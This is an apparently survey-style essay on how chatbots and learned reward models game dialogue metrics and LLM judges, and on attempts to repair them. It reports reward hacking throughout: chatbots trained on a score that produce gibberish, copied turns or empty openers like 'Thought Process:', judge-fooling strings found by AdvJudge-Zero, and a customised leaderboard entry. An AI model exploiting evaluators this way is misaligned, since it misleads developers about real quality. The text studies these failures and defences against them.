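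The clearest case of a competitor tailoring an entry to a chatbot leaderboard comes from LMArena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to voters. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and changed their rules. They said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that others could see what people had voted for.

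## Attempts to make metrics resist degenerate responses

Deriu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no remedy for the weaknesses they had found. In a workshop report from the same year, Mehri and colleagues described gaming as under-researched. They wrote that a metric should give low scores to bad responses, including those that a chatbot discovers while training on the metric, and should give a paraphrase about the same score as the original. A metric needs to do both, because it could resist most attacks by marking down everything unusual, but it would then also give low scores to good responses with uncommon wording.

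Researchers have tried to make metrics resist degenerate responses, mostly by changing the metrics' training data. Other approaches leave the metric unchanged and change how developers use its score.

### Harder bad examples

A metric trained with only random responses as bad examples can learn to treat words shared with the context as a sign of relevance. The obvious fix is to add bad examples that also share words with the context.

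Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, asked annotators to write adversarial responses that were fluent but irrelevant, built around words picked from the conversation. In one conversation, someone boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute and calls it a piece of cake. One adversarial response is "Push up the window and look out for a minute", and another offers a piece of cake before the gym. The resulting dataset, DailyDialog++, has five relevant responses for each of 19,071 contexts, and five adversarial responses for 11,429 of them.

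The researchers also built a metric called DEB by further training BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, on about 654 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, and then fine-tuning it on DailyDialog++. They compared DEB with four older metrics, including BERT+DNN, a small network on top of an unchanged BERT, and RUBER-Large, which uses an older type of network. Each metric had to sort relevant responses from bad ones, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

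| Metric | Bad examples in training | Accuracy, random bad responses | Accuracy, adversarial bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| | Adversarial | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| | Both | 73.9% | 86.6% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| | Adversarial | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| | Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

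Extensive training on Reddit did little to protect DEB against adversarial responses. When fine-tuned with only random responses as negative examples, it classified just 45.6 per cent of adversarial responses as irrelevant. Adding the adversarial responses for 100 contexts, 1 per cent of those available, raised this to 70.9 per cent. Adding all the available adversarial responses raised DEB's accuracy on such responses by 26 points without reducing its accuracy on random ones.

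These gains are large, but the metrics may have learned to recognise the annotators' habits more than irrelevance itself. After training, each of the five metrics had a higher best accuracy on the adversarial responses, which were meant to be harder, than on random ones. Annotators judged that about 5 per cent of the random responses happened to be relevant, but this would lower a perfect metric's accuracy by only about 2.5 points, and BERT+DNN's gap was 13. The problem was clearest when BERT+DNN trained on adversarial examples alone, as it then rejected them well but accepted many irrelevant random sentences. Length is one possible clue, since the adversarial responses averaged 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1.

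The experiments also don't show whether the gain carries over to other attacks. Sai and colleagues tested reversed and jumbled sentences, but only on metrics whose only bad training examples were random. DEB accepted 60.0 per cent of relevant responses with their words reversed and 69.3 per cent with their words jumbled, compared with 87.9 per cent of unchanged ones. The experiments included no stock replies, because the annotators were told to avoid short generic responses and the researchers avoided them when drawing the random ones.

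Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, had a language model write the bad examples, which avoids the cost of annotators. They used two methods:

- **Mask-and-fill** blanks out parts of a relevant utterance, and the model fills the gaps as if the utterance belonged to a different conversation. A hotel guest who is asked about their stay might then say that they enjoyed the marriage.
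- **Keyword guidance** makes the model respond to a different conversation while using keywords from the real one. Someone asks how long it took to get a licence, and the response is "We will bring our license and documents."

They tested the resulting metrics on the human-written adversarial responses in DailyDialog++. A BERT-based metric was 77.8 per cent accurate after training with random examples, 87.5 per cent with mask-and-fill, 87.0 per cent with the better keyword method and 91.2 per cent with human-written examples. This is better evidence of transfer than the 2020 results, because the training and test examples came from different sources. The type of example mattered, however, as training with simple edits to a good response, such as swapping names or negating a sentence, gave an accuracy of only 77.2 per cent.

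Gupta and colleagues also came close to testing for parrots. On PersonaChat, the metric had to pick the true response from ten candidates. Sometimes the other nine were random, and sometimes one of the nine was a turn from the context. These are the shares of cases in which it ranked the true response first:

| Bad examples in training | Nine random responses | Eight random responses and a copied turn | Difference |
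|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 points |
| Mask-and-fill | 89.0% | 87.1% | 1.9 points |
| Keyword guidance | 88.4% | 85.6% | 2.8 points |

(The paper prints these numbers under the heading of another ranking measure, but the two headings must be swapped, since the values are otherwise impossible.)

Metrics trained on harder examples were much less vulnerable to the copied turn. Mask-and-fill used altered turns from the context, so its training examples already somewhat resembled copies. The keyword method used only single words, so its result is more encouraging.

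Its scores also correlated with human ratings at 0.40, compared with 0.31 for random examples and 0.37 for human-written ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to write the kinds of mistakes that chatbots make. The metrics still gave low scores to good but indirect replies, such as answering an invitation to a concert with "It is supposed to rain this week."

Neither group trained a chatbot on a repaired metric's score. We therefore know that harder examples help against similar bad responses, including copies to some extent, but not what other responses a chatbot would have found to score well.

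### Training against an attacker

Gao and colleagues used an attacker model to search for the bad examples when they built ATT. In the attack phase of each round, they trained a copy of DialoGPT with reinforcement learning to raise the classifier's score, and stopped once the classifier's accuracy fell below a threshold or after a set number of steps. In the defence phase, they trained the classifier on the attacker's responses until its accuracy recovered. They planned to stop when the classifier stayed accurate for several rounds in a row, which took about 30 rounds.

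They also kept the responses from all earlier rounds in the training data. Without them, the classifier learned to resist the latest attacker but became worse at resisting earlier ones, and its accuracy against some of them fell below 50 per cent. They reset the attacker to the original DialoGPT at the start of each round because early attackers often succeeded with ungrammatical text, and an attacker that has learned to write badly is hard to retrain to write well.

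The game improved the classifier considerably. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the classifier picks the human response over the machine's, so guessing would again give 50 per cent.

| Source of the machine response | Ordinary training | ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attacker from the game | 51.8% | 85.3% |
| DialoGPT, words drawn at random | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-3, most likely words | 69.9% | 85.7% |
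| GPT-3, words drawn at random | 46.0% | 62.6% |

ATT was not trained against GPT-3, so what it learned extends beyond its own attackers. But when Deriu and colleagues trained Blenderbot to maximise ATT's score, Blenderbot still produced gibberish that scored far above human responses.

The way Gao and colleagues ran the game probably allowed this. Each attack phase ended once the attacker had found one good enough weakness, and the next attacker started from DialoGPT again, so the search stayed fairly close to what DialoGPT would write anyway. Blenderbot had a different starting point and kept training long after it had found something that worked.

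The stopping rule was also based on average accuracy, which settled above 75 per cent. A classifier can meet that standard and still prefer the machine's response in almost a quarter of cases, and a chatbot can score well by repeating a single sentence that the classifier rates highly in every context.

Adversarial training removes the weaknesses that the attacker finds and any others that the classifier learns to recognise from the same examples. Suppose a metric overrates 1,000 stock sentences that have nothing in common. If each round of training removes one, 970 remain after thirty rounds, and a chatbot trained on the score has nearly as many to exploit as before. If the sentences were instead similar enough for each round to teach the metric a rule covering 100 of them, ten rounds could be enough. ATT's results against GPT-3 suggest that it learned some general rules, but the gibberish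 shows that they didn't cover everything. ATT was trained on Reddit, whereas Deriu and colleagues attacked it on other corpora. Repeating the attack on Reddit conversations would show how much of the failure was due to the change of data.

### Combining metrics

If one metric overrates copies and another overrates gibberish, using both might prevent a chatbot from exploiting either. According to Deriu and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues compared metrics in 2021 and found none robust to every change, but saw potential in combining several in an ensemble. Mehri and colleagues report that combined metrics tend to correlate better with human ratings. But those correlations come from ordinary responses, so they can't show whether a combination is harder to game.

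Suppose a developer has 470,000 sentences, as in the attack on ADEM, and each metric badly overrates 1 per cent of them. One metric overrates 4,700 sentences. If the errors are independent, two metrics both overrate about 47, and three metrics all overrate fewer than one on average. If the metrics share the same flaw, all three overrate the same 4,700 sentences, and the developer gains nothing from using more than one.

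How much the errors of real metrics overlap depends on the attack. In Khalid and Lee's tests, DialogRPT erred on 98 per cent of responses that began with a copied turn, and the GPT-2 coherence metric erred on 1 per cent. If both metrics scored the same conversations, both erred on at most 1 per cent of them. For dull responses, the error rates were 48 and 78 per cent, which add up to 126 per cent, so on the same assumption both erred on at least 26 per cent of the conversations. Combining the metrics would largely solve the problem of copied turns but leave much of the problem of dull responses.

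The USR score shows the risk of combining metrics that share a flaw. Its retrieval and masked-language parts were trained on different tasks, but both tend to score copies highly, so the combined score does too.

How the metrics are combined also affects which response scores higher. Suppose two metrics both give a human response 0.8, but give a copy 1.0 and 0.7. The copy scores higher under the average (0.85 against 0.80) and under ATT's method, which takes the square root of the product (0.84 against 0.80). Taking the lower of the two scores puts the human response ahead, at 0.8 against 0.7. The minimum is therefore safer when one metric detects the fault, but the developer first has to put both metrics on a comparable scale, and a good response gets a low score if either metric wrongly rates it low.

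An ensemble is also a metric of the form R(c, r), so a developer can look for degenerate responses in the usual way, by training a chatbot on its score. The search will probably be harder if the members have different weaknesses, but the developer has to run it to find out. ATT combined two classifiers and still had a maximum made of swear words and exclamation marks.

### Penalising drift from the original chatbot

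Developers can also leave the metric unchanged and restrict how far the chatbot may move to raise its score. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training increases the average of

R(c, r) − β log(π(r | c) / π₀(r | c))

where π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the original chatbot and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the chatbot's responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence.

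The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(r | c) · e^(R(c, r)/β)

A response can therefore become common if it scores well or if the original chatbot already gave it often, but one that starts with a low probability needs a high score to make up for it. In an invented example, ordinary replies start with almost all the probability, a better reply starts at 1 per cent and scores 0.1 higher, and a degenerate response starts at one in a million and scores 0.3 higher.

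| β | Ordinary replies | Better reply | Degenerate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.002% |
| 0.03 | 76.6% | 21.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.02 | 17.2% | 25.8% | 56.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.002% | 99.998% |

With a penalty strength of β = 0.03, the chatbot gives the better reply far more often than before and rarely gives the degenerate one. With a slightly weaker penalty, it mostly gives the degenerate one. To calculate the right strength in advance, a developer would need to know the degenerate response's score and starting probability, and a developer who knew these would hardly need the penalty.

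The penalty also offers little protection against bad responses that the original chatbot is already relatively likely to give. If the degenerate response in the example started with a probability of 0.1 per cent, as a stock expression of sympathy might, its probability would rise to about 95 per cent at β = 0.03.

The penalty does not change the metric, so the degenerate response still gets the highest score, and someone who submits it to a leaderboard by hand will benefit whatever the value of β. In training, the penalty is useful mainly for slowing optimisation, and the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that it has much the same effect as stopping earlier.

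A surge in the KL divergence can also be a warning sign. In the run where the model learned to answer with "Thought Process:", Zhao and colleagues saw the divergence surge as the answers collapsed, unlike in a run that went well. A developer monitoring it could have stopped the run. But a rise alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a chatbot also moves away from its original version when it improves.

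### Retraining LLM judges

After finding that LLM judges accept empty answers, Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, to reject them. They started with 160,000 answers that other researchers had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences typically announce a plan, such as "we need to find the mode, median, and average", without solving anything. Zhao and colleagues labelled all 20,000 as wrong and added them to the original training data.

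None of the ten empty answers used for testing was in the training data. On Multi-subject RLVR, a general benchmark, the smaller judge accepted none of the ten, and the larger one accepted them in about 0.1 per cent of cases. On NaturalReasoning, the smaller judge accepted a lone colon for 2.9 per cent of the questions, and the larger judge accepted a lone comma for 5.1 per cent. The 20,000 added examples were all opening sentences of solutions, so the judges' resistance to punctuation marks and blank spaces transferred from training on those sentences.

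The repair didn't make the smaller judge worse at ordinary grading, although the 20,000 extra wrong answers could have made it too ready to reject correct ones. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

However, the added sentences explain only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B, the underlying model, accepted an average of 12.6 per cent of the empty answers. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and was trained on the original 160,000 answers, accepted 1.1 per cent, so ordinary training in grading answers had already removed most of the problem. The added sentences mattered for the worst cases, which count most in training. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:" for 10.9 per cent of the questions, while Master-RM-7B, which was trained with the added sentences, accepted it for 2.0 per cent.

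Testing a judge with ten fixed texts is still a narrow test. *AdvJudge-Zero* describes a search that needs no known examples. It builds short strings from tokens to which the judge assigns high probability where the answer should be, so that a chatbot in training could plausibly produce them too. The researchers ran the search on six open judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four datasets each. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the resulting sets of strings led the judge to accept more than 90 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 54 to 72 per cent for Zhao and colleagues' ten texts. Some of the strings also worked on a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

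This result shows that a judge's results on the ten known texts can greatly understate how often a search will succeed. It doesn't show that Master-RM would fail, because the judges tested were not the retrained ones. Zhao and colleagues say that future tests should cover phrases that normally come at the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the answer.

A judge for conversation would also need different bad examples. Zhao and colleagues could label all 20,000 first sentences of mathematical solutions as bad without reading them, because such a sentence is almost never a complete answer. In conversation, the first sentence of a reply is often a good reply by itself, so labelling these sentences as bad would train the judge to penalise brevity.

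### Correcting a metric with human ratings

Even a flawed metric can help to compare two chatbots if a developer knows how often it errs. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, propose measuring the error rate on a small sample that people have also rated. For each conversation, both the metric and the people rate one chatbot's response as better, or the two as equal.

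It is easiest to see how the correction works without draws. Let p be the share of conversations in which people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. The metric prefers A with probability a when people do, and with probability b when people prefer B. The share m in which the metric prefers A is then

m = a·p + b·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (m − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the rated sample gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, and the metric prefers A in 60 per cent of a much larger set of conversations. The corrected value is p = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The chatbots are equally good, and A's apparent lead came from the metric's bias towards it.

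The full method includes draws and treats a and b as uncertain because they come from a small sample. It declares a winner only when the probability that one chatbot is better exceeds 97.5 per cent. Otherwise, it requires more human ratings.

Deriu and colleagues tested the correction with five metrics, including DEB and MAUDE, on several chatbots. With the metrics alone, only 47 per cent of the comparisons between chatbots gave the same result as the full human evaluation, and 10 per cent gave the wrong winner. In most of the other errors, the metrics showed a difference that the human ratings didn't support. With the correction, 87 to 93 per cent of comparisons gave the same result and none gave the wrong winner, and the procedure needed about half of the human ratings. The metrics accounted for only a small part of this saving. The same procedure with human ratings alone matched the full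 evaluation in 93 per cent of comparisons and needed 59 per cent of the ratings, because it stops collecting them once a comparison is clear.

The correction works only while a and b stay the same. Deriu and colleagues found that a and b differ for every pair of systems, so developers have to measure them again for each new pair. They attribute this to a bias in the metrics towards kinds of output that only some systems produce.

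Training a chatbot on the metric makes this much worse, because the chatbot learns to produce the kind of output that the metric overrates. Suppose that after such training, people prefer chatbot A in only 20 per cent of conversations. The metric scores A higher in 90 per cent of the conversations where people prefer A, and in 70 per cent of those where they don't. It therefore scores A higher in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 74 per cent of all conversations. A developer who still uses the old values of a and b gets p = 0.34/0.4 = 0.85 instead of the true 0.2, and wrongly concludes that A has become much better.

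New ratings would correct the mistake, but the metric would be less useful than before. Sampling error in m is divided by a − b, which has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2, so the same number of conversations gives an estimate with twice the error. If the metric always preferred A, a − b would be zero and only the human ratings would be informative.

Mehri and colleagues point out that a new version of a chatbot may need new ratings, which is a burden when developers make many versions. Reinforcement learning produces a slightly different version with every update, and nobody can pay people to rate thousands of them. But a developer who only wants to detect a collapse needs very few ratings. If 90 per cent of a chatbot's responses have become obviously bad, the chance that five randomly chosen ones all look fine is 1 in 100,000. Detecting a gradual drift towards longer or more flattering responses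 would take far more ratings, and raters who like such responses might not mark them down.

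## Whether training on form alone makes every metric vulnerable

Most of the metrics that researchers have gamed were trained mainly on text, and they may fail because they never learned what the text means. If so, a metric trained on text alone would always rate some nonsense very highly, and better training data would only change which nonsense. This explanation extends a well-known argument about language models.

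### The argument from form

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In their account, meaning is the relation between a form, such as a written sentence, and the speaker's communicative intent. A collection of texts contains the sentences but not the intents, so a learner that sees only the texts has nothing to relate the sentences to.

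They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting which messages follow which, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself, and its replies look sensible. Then the speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has no experience of coconuts or catapults, so it can't understand them. (It could still send back some general praise, and the speaker might be quite happy with that.)

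Bender and Koller were writing about language models. Extending their argument to metrics takes three more steps:

1. A metric that hasn't learned what speakers mean has to judge a response by surface signs, such as fluent phrasing or words shared with the context.
2. A text can have all of these signs without making sense as a response.
3. Some senseless response therefore gets the highest score, and anyone who searches for high scores will find it.

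The degenerate responses that Deriu and colleagues found fit this description well. A copy of the context shares all its topic words, and a chain of stock phrases is easy to predict. However, Deriu and colleagues' 2022 paper only reports that the metrics fail and doesn't make this argument.

### What a lack of understanding implies

The argument treats three separate claims as one: that the metric lacks understanding, that some nonsense gets its highest score, and that a practical search will find this nonsense. A metric can lack understanding without giving any nonsense a high score.

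An LLM judge accepted "Thought Process:" as the answer to most questions, although it had the correct solution to compare it with. A program that accepts an answer only if it matches the solution character for character works entirely on form, yet it would have rejected that opener every time. The program is a poor judge for a different reason, since it also rejects "1/2" when the solution is "0.5".

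Such a program wouldn't work for conversation, because nobody can list all the good replies. A dialogue metric has to accept unseen replies based on their resemblance to good ones. The argument therefore also has to assume that some senseless response has whatever resemblance the metric relies on, at least as strongly as good responses do. This is plausible for most trained metrics, but it has to be shown for each one, and showing that the metric lacks understanding isn't enough.

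Some of the degenerate responses were also easy to recognise from form alone. Deriu and colleagues identified copies automatically by measuring how much of the context they repeated. A metric could use the same measure to give copies a low score without taking their meaning into account. The metrics had not learned to reject these responses, although the text contained enough information to do so.

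A defender of the argument could reply that if one surface sign is blocked, the search will only find another, and the number of possible responses gives this reply some support. There are about 10⁵⁴ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If a metric wrongly gave top marks to only one in 10³⁰, about 10²⁴ pieces of gibberish would still score highly, and it would be surprising if any trained metric were more accurate than that. But this calculation assumes only that the metric occasionally makes mistakes, so it applies equally to a metric that understands language and still makes them.

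The calculation also doesn't show that anyone would find the gibberish. Trying random strings at a million per second would take about 10²⁴ seconds on average to produce one success, more than two million times the age of the universe. Reinforcement learning can be much faster, but it needs scores that rise along the way, and under USR's masked-language part it apparently failed to find even a plain copy of the context.

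### Whether text can teach meaning

Many researchers also reject the premise that text can't teach meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus example assumes a word's meaning depends on the objects it refers to. Words such as "justice" have no obvious object, and people can think about things that don't exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by its objects. A country could make its stamps from glass or sell them only online, and people would still call them stamps because of how they relate to payment, letters and delivery.

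Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. A model may be able to recover some of these relations from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. The octopus would know some parts of the role of "coconut" but not others, such as what coconuts look like.

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, nobody can tell from a metric's training data alone whether it has learned any meaning. A researcher would have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This undermines the first step of the argument from form, but it isn't a defence of any particular metric. Piantadosi and Hill were writing about large language models. ADEM's average score hardly changed when researchers reversed the words, so a metric like that probably captured very little of how the words relate.

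Other replies accept that reference matters and argue that text can supply it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference from the people who wrote their training data. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used his name. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) agrees with Bender and Koller about random marks with no connection to the world, but points out that ordinary text does have such a connection.

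These replies also have some experimental support. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how researchers can map a language model's word vectors onto a vision model's accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. The octopus's statistics might therefore contain more information about coconuts than the story suggests, although the octopus would still need a way to find the mapping.

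The dispute is partly about definitions. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on whether meaning is only reference or also includes what the philosopher Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object. About half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, a result also reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The disagreement continued in 2025, when Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* defended the view in its title against critics such as Bender and Hanna, who had written that same year that the models only manipulate form.

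Formal results are more useful for judging metrics because they specify what a learner can't get from text. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied assertions, passages that give indirect clues to meaning, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. They asked whether a learner could use such clues to build representations that preserve relations like "these two expressions mean the same".

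A learner can do this if the language is strongly transparent, which roughly means that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. "2 + 3" is always 5, but the meaning of "I'll have the same" depends on what somebody else ordered. Without transparency, the task can become uncomputable, meaning no algorithm could always complete it. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports a similar experiment with models like GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the model USR is built on. The models learned to evaluate expressions in a transparent logic language from the expressions alone, and did much worse when the researchers removed the transparency.

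Conversation is far from transparent, since the meaning of "yes" depends on the question it answers. These results are therefore a good reason to doubt that a metric trained on text fully captures the meaning of dialogue. But scoring a string of swear words below an ordinary reply doesn't require identifying exactly which expressions are equivalent.

The most recent limit comes from Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. They treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the context C and the utterance U as random variables. The uncertainty about the meaning for someone who knows only the utterance is

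H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

where H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even in context and I(M; C | U) is the part that the context would resolve. If there are k possible meanings, the probability P of recovering the right one from the utterance alone can't exceed

1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(P)) / log(k − 1)

where H₂(P) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability P. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Wittgenstein in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to mean that a co-worker should bring him one. Suppose the shout could have five meanings, all equally likely to someone who can't see the building site. Then H(M | U) is 2.32 bits and the limit is 1 − (2.32 − 0.72)/2 = 0.2, or one in five. More training text can't raise it, because the missing information isn't in the utterance.

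A dialogue metric is less restricted than this, because its input also includes the previous turns, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context. The limit also applies to anyone who has only the text, including a crowdworker who rates a transcript. People reject most degenerate responses using the same input as the metric, so missing information in the input can't explain why the metric scores them highly.

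### Responses unlike the training data

A simpler explanation is that training leaves a metric's scores unconstrained on responses unlike its training data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that reward functions learned from human data often fail on behaviour outside the range seen in training. Deriu and Cieliebak blamed the same problem when a chatbot trained on AutoJudge's score became incoherent.

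A metric can have a low average error and still be completely wrong about some responses. Suppose that true quality and the metric's scores both run from 0 to 1, and that the metric's average squared error on ordinary responses is only 0.01. The metric could be perfect on 99 per cent of those responses and have an error of 1 on the rest. If one kind of response makes up a millionth of the data, complete failure on it adds only 0.000001 to the average, which no developer would notice. If that kind of response never appears in the data, the metric can give it any score without affecting the average.

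A chatbot that trains on the metric changes how often each response occurs. Once it gives the one-in-a-million response every time, the metric's average squared error on the chatbot's output is 1 instead of 0.01. The same would happen to a model that scored photographs or chess moves, so the problem isn't specific to meaning.

If the cause is missing data, new examples should remove the weaknesses they cover and similar ones, whereas if the cause is that text can't convey meaning, more text should mostly teach the metric different surface signs. The results of repairs so far support the missing-data explanation. Gupta and colleagues used examples written by a language model to make a metric much less vulnerable to copied turns, although most of the examples weren't copies. After Zhao and colleagues trained judges on the opening sentences of solutions, the judges also rejected most blank spaces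 and punctuation marks.

This evidence isn't decisive, because both explanations predict that some weaknesses will remain until the training data cover everything a chatbot might produce. After ATT's developers trained it against an attacker for about 30 rounds, another chatbot still found gibberish that ATT scored highly, which is consistent with both explanations.

BlenderLM and USR's masked-language part score stock phrases highly because their developers chose to measure predictability, which isn't the same as quality, and such phrases really are predictable. Here too, missing data can't explain the high scores. With unlimited training text, the two metrics would estimate predictability more accurately and the phrases would still score well.

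### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Any score that differs from what people really want carries some risk when a chatbot optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this risk exists in principle. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under each function. If J₁ is the true quality of a chatbot's responses and J₂ the average score from a metric, then changing the chatbot from π′ to π raises the score and lowers the quality.

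The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, two reward functions that are not hackable must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same average reward. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. A conversation that ends after one reply fits these assumptions if each context is treated as a situation, each response is treated as an action and length is limited.

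The theorem is stricter than it may sound. Here is an invented metric that ranks three responses to the same context perfectly:

| Response | True quality | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Dull | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A chatbot that always gives the dull response has an average quality of 0.5 and an average score of 0.6. Another chatbot gives the good response 55 per cent of the time and the bad one otherwise. Its average quality is higher, at 0.55, but its average score is lower, at 0.495. The metric is therefore hackable, even though its rank correlation with true quality is 1.

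The disagreement arises because the metric overrates the dull response relative to the other two. With a score of 0.45 for that response, no two chatbots would come out in the wrong order. In general, when chatbots can mix responses in any proportion, a metric is safe in this strict sense only if

R(c, r) = a · q(c, r) + b(c)

where q is true quality, a is a positive constant that is the same in every context, and b may vary with the context because the chatbot doesn't choose it. It is hard to imagine a real metric that fits this equation exactly.

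The proof relies on the average reward being a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some direction increases one and decreases the other. An open set of policies leaves room to move a little way in that direction. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting the policies to those that are nearly optimal, or that nearly always take the same action, doesn't help, because these sets contain open sets too.

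The theorem doesn't strictly cover a real chatbot, because a network with 400 million weights can produce only a tiny subset of the possible probability distributions over 10⁵⁴ responses, and this subset contains no open set. But similar reasoning applies to the weights. If the gradients of average score and average quality point in different directions at some setting of the weights, some small change from there will raise the score and lower the quality. If the metric is imperfect, the two gradients are very unlikely to agree everywhere.

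The theorem doesn't depend on whether the metric learned from text. It applies equally to a robot's reward based on cameras and touch sensors, and to a person's ratings if they aren't a perfect measure of quality.

However, the theorem doesn't show that nonsense gets the highest score, or that optimisation will make a chatbot worse. A chatbot that maximised the score in the example above would always give the good response. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still recommend checking any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

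*Correlated Proxies* proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only rewards that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the original chatbot. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. By this definition, the metric in the example isn't hackable whatever the original chatbot was like, but a metric that scores a string of swear words highest is hackable for almost any chatbot. *Repairing Reward Functions* also proves that rewards corrected by its feedback-based method aren't hackable in this sense. So although nearly every imperfect reward is hackable under the strict definition, some can still be safe to maximise.

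The results are also more favourable when there are only a few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is a reward that is neither hackable nor trivial but orders them differently from the true reward, by treating some policies as equal where the true reward doesn't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this holds only if the policies' frequencies of taking each action don't all lie on one line. With only two chatbots, for example, they always do, and a metric can only agree with people about which is better, reverse the order or score both the same.

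A developer who uses a metric to choose among five finished chatbots is in this safer position, because an imperfect metric may still rank them correctly. But the proof shows only that suitable metrics exist, so the developer still needs human ratings to check whether a particular metric is suitable.

### Metrics trained on ratings, and human raters

ADEM learned from human ratings, and it still scored a stock greeting above most human responses. This may count against the argument from form, depending on whether ratings contain more than form. A person who gives a response 1 out of 5 has understood it, and the rating adds some of that judgement to the training data. Cheng and Cotterell take this view of the preference judgements that developers use to train chatbots. They describe these judgements as a signal about successful communication that plain text lacks.

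But the signal can be very small. A rating on a five-point scale holds at most 2.32 bits, so one rating for each of the 4,104 rated responses in ADEM's dataset comes to at most about 1.2 kilobytes. A rating also doesn't include the reason for it, and two raters may both give a response a 1, one because it is rude and the other because it is irrelevant. ADEM used the ratings only to fit its scoring function, and the network that turned sentences into vectors had learned from text alone. Its failure therefore shows that training on some human judgement isn't enough to protect a metric, but it doesn't show that a metric trained on far more would also fail.

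DialogRPT learned from far more human feedback, 133 million pairs of Reddit comments, which is about 17 megabytes if each pair holds one bit about which comment people reacted to more. It still gave higher scores to responses that began with "teacher:". Votes are a poor measure of quality, though, so this may reflect Reddit voting more than human judgement. BLEURT and the reward models are better examples because people had judged the quality of the texts themselves. BLEURT still gave high scores to a sentence about a hotel, whatever the correct translation was.

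If ratings and preferences are more than form, the argument from form doesn't apply to ADEM, BLEURT or the reward models, and something else must explain why they failed. If they are only form, the argument applies to nearly every scorer that researchers have tested, including those that resisted most attacks, so it can't explain why some did so much better than others.

GPT-4o is the clearest example of a metric that did better. It resisted most of Vasselli and colleagues' hand-made attacks, and it failed much less often than GPT-3.5 on repeated context. It may have learned more about meaning than GPT-3.5, or it may have learned better surface signs. The attack results don't show which.

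GPT-4o also isn't a clean test of training on form alone. Cheng and Cotterell point out that the most capable language models no longer learn from text alone, mainly because developers also train them on human preferences. Vasselli and colleagues also used a fixed list of attacks instead of searching for the responses that the judge scores highest. A better test would start with two copies of the same model, train one further on human judgements or images and the other on more text, and run the same search against both.

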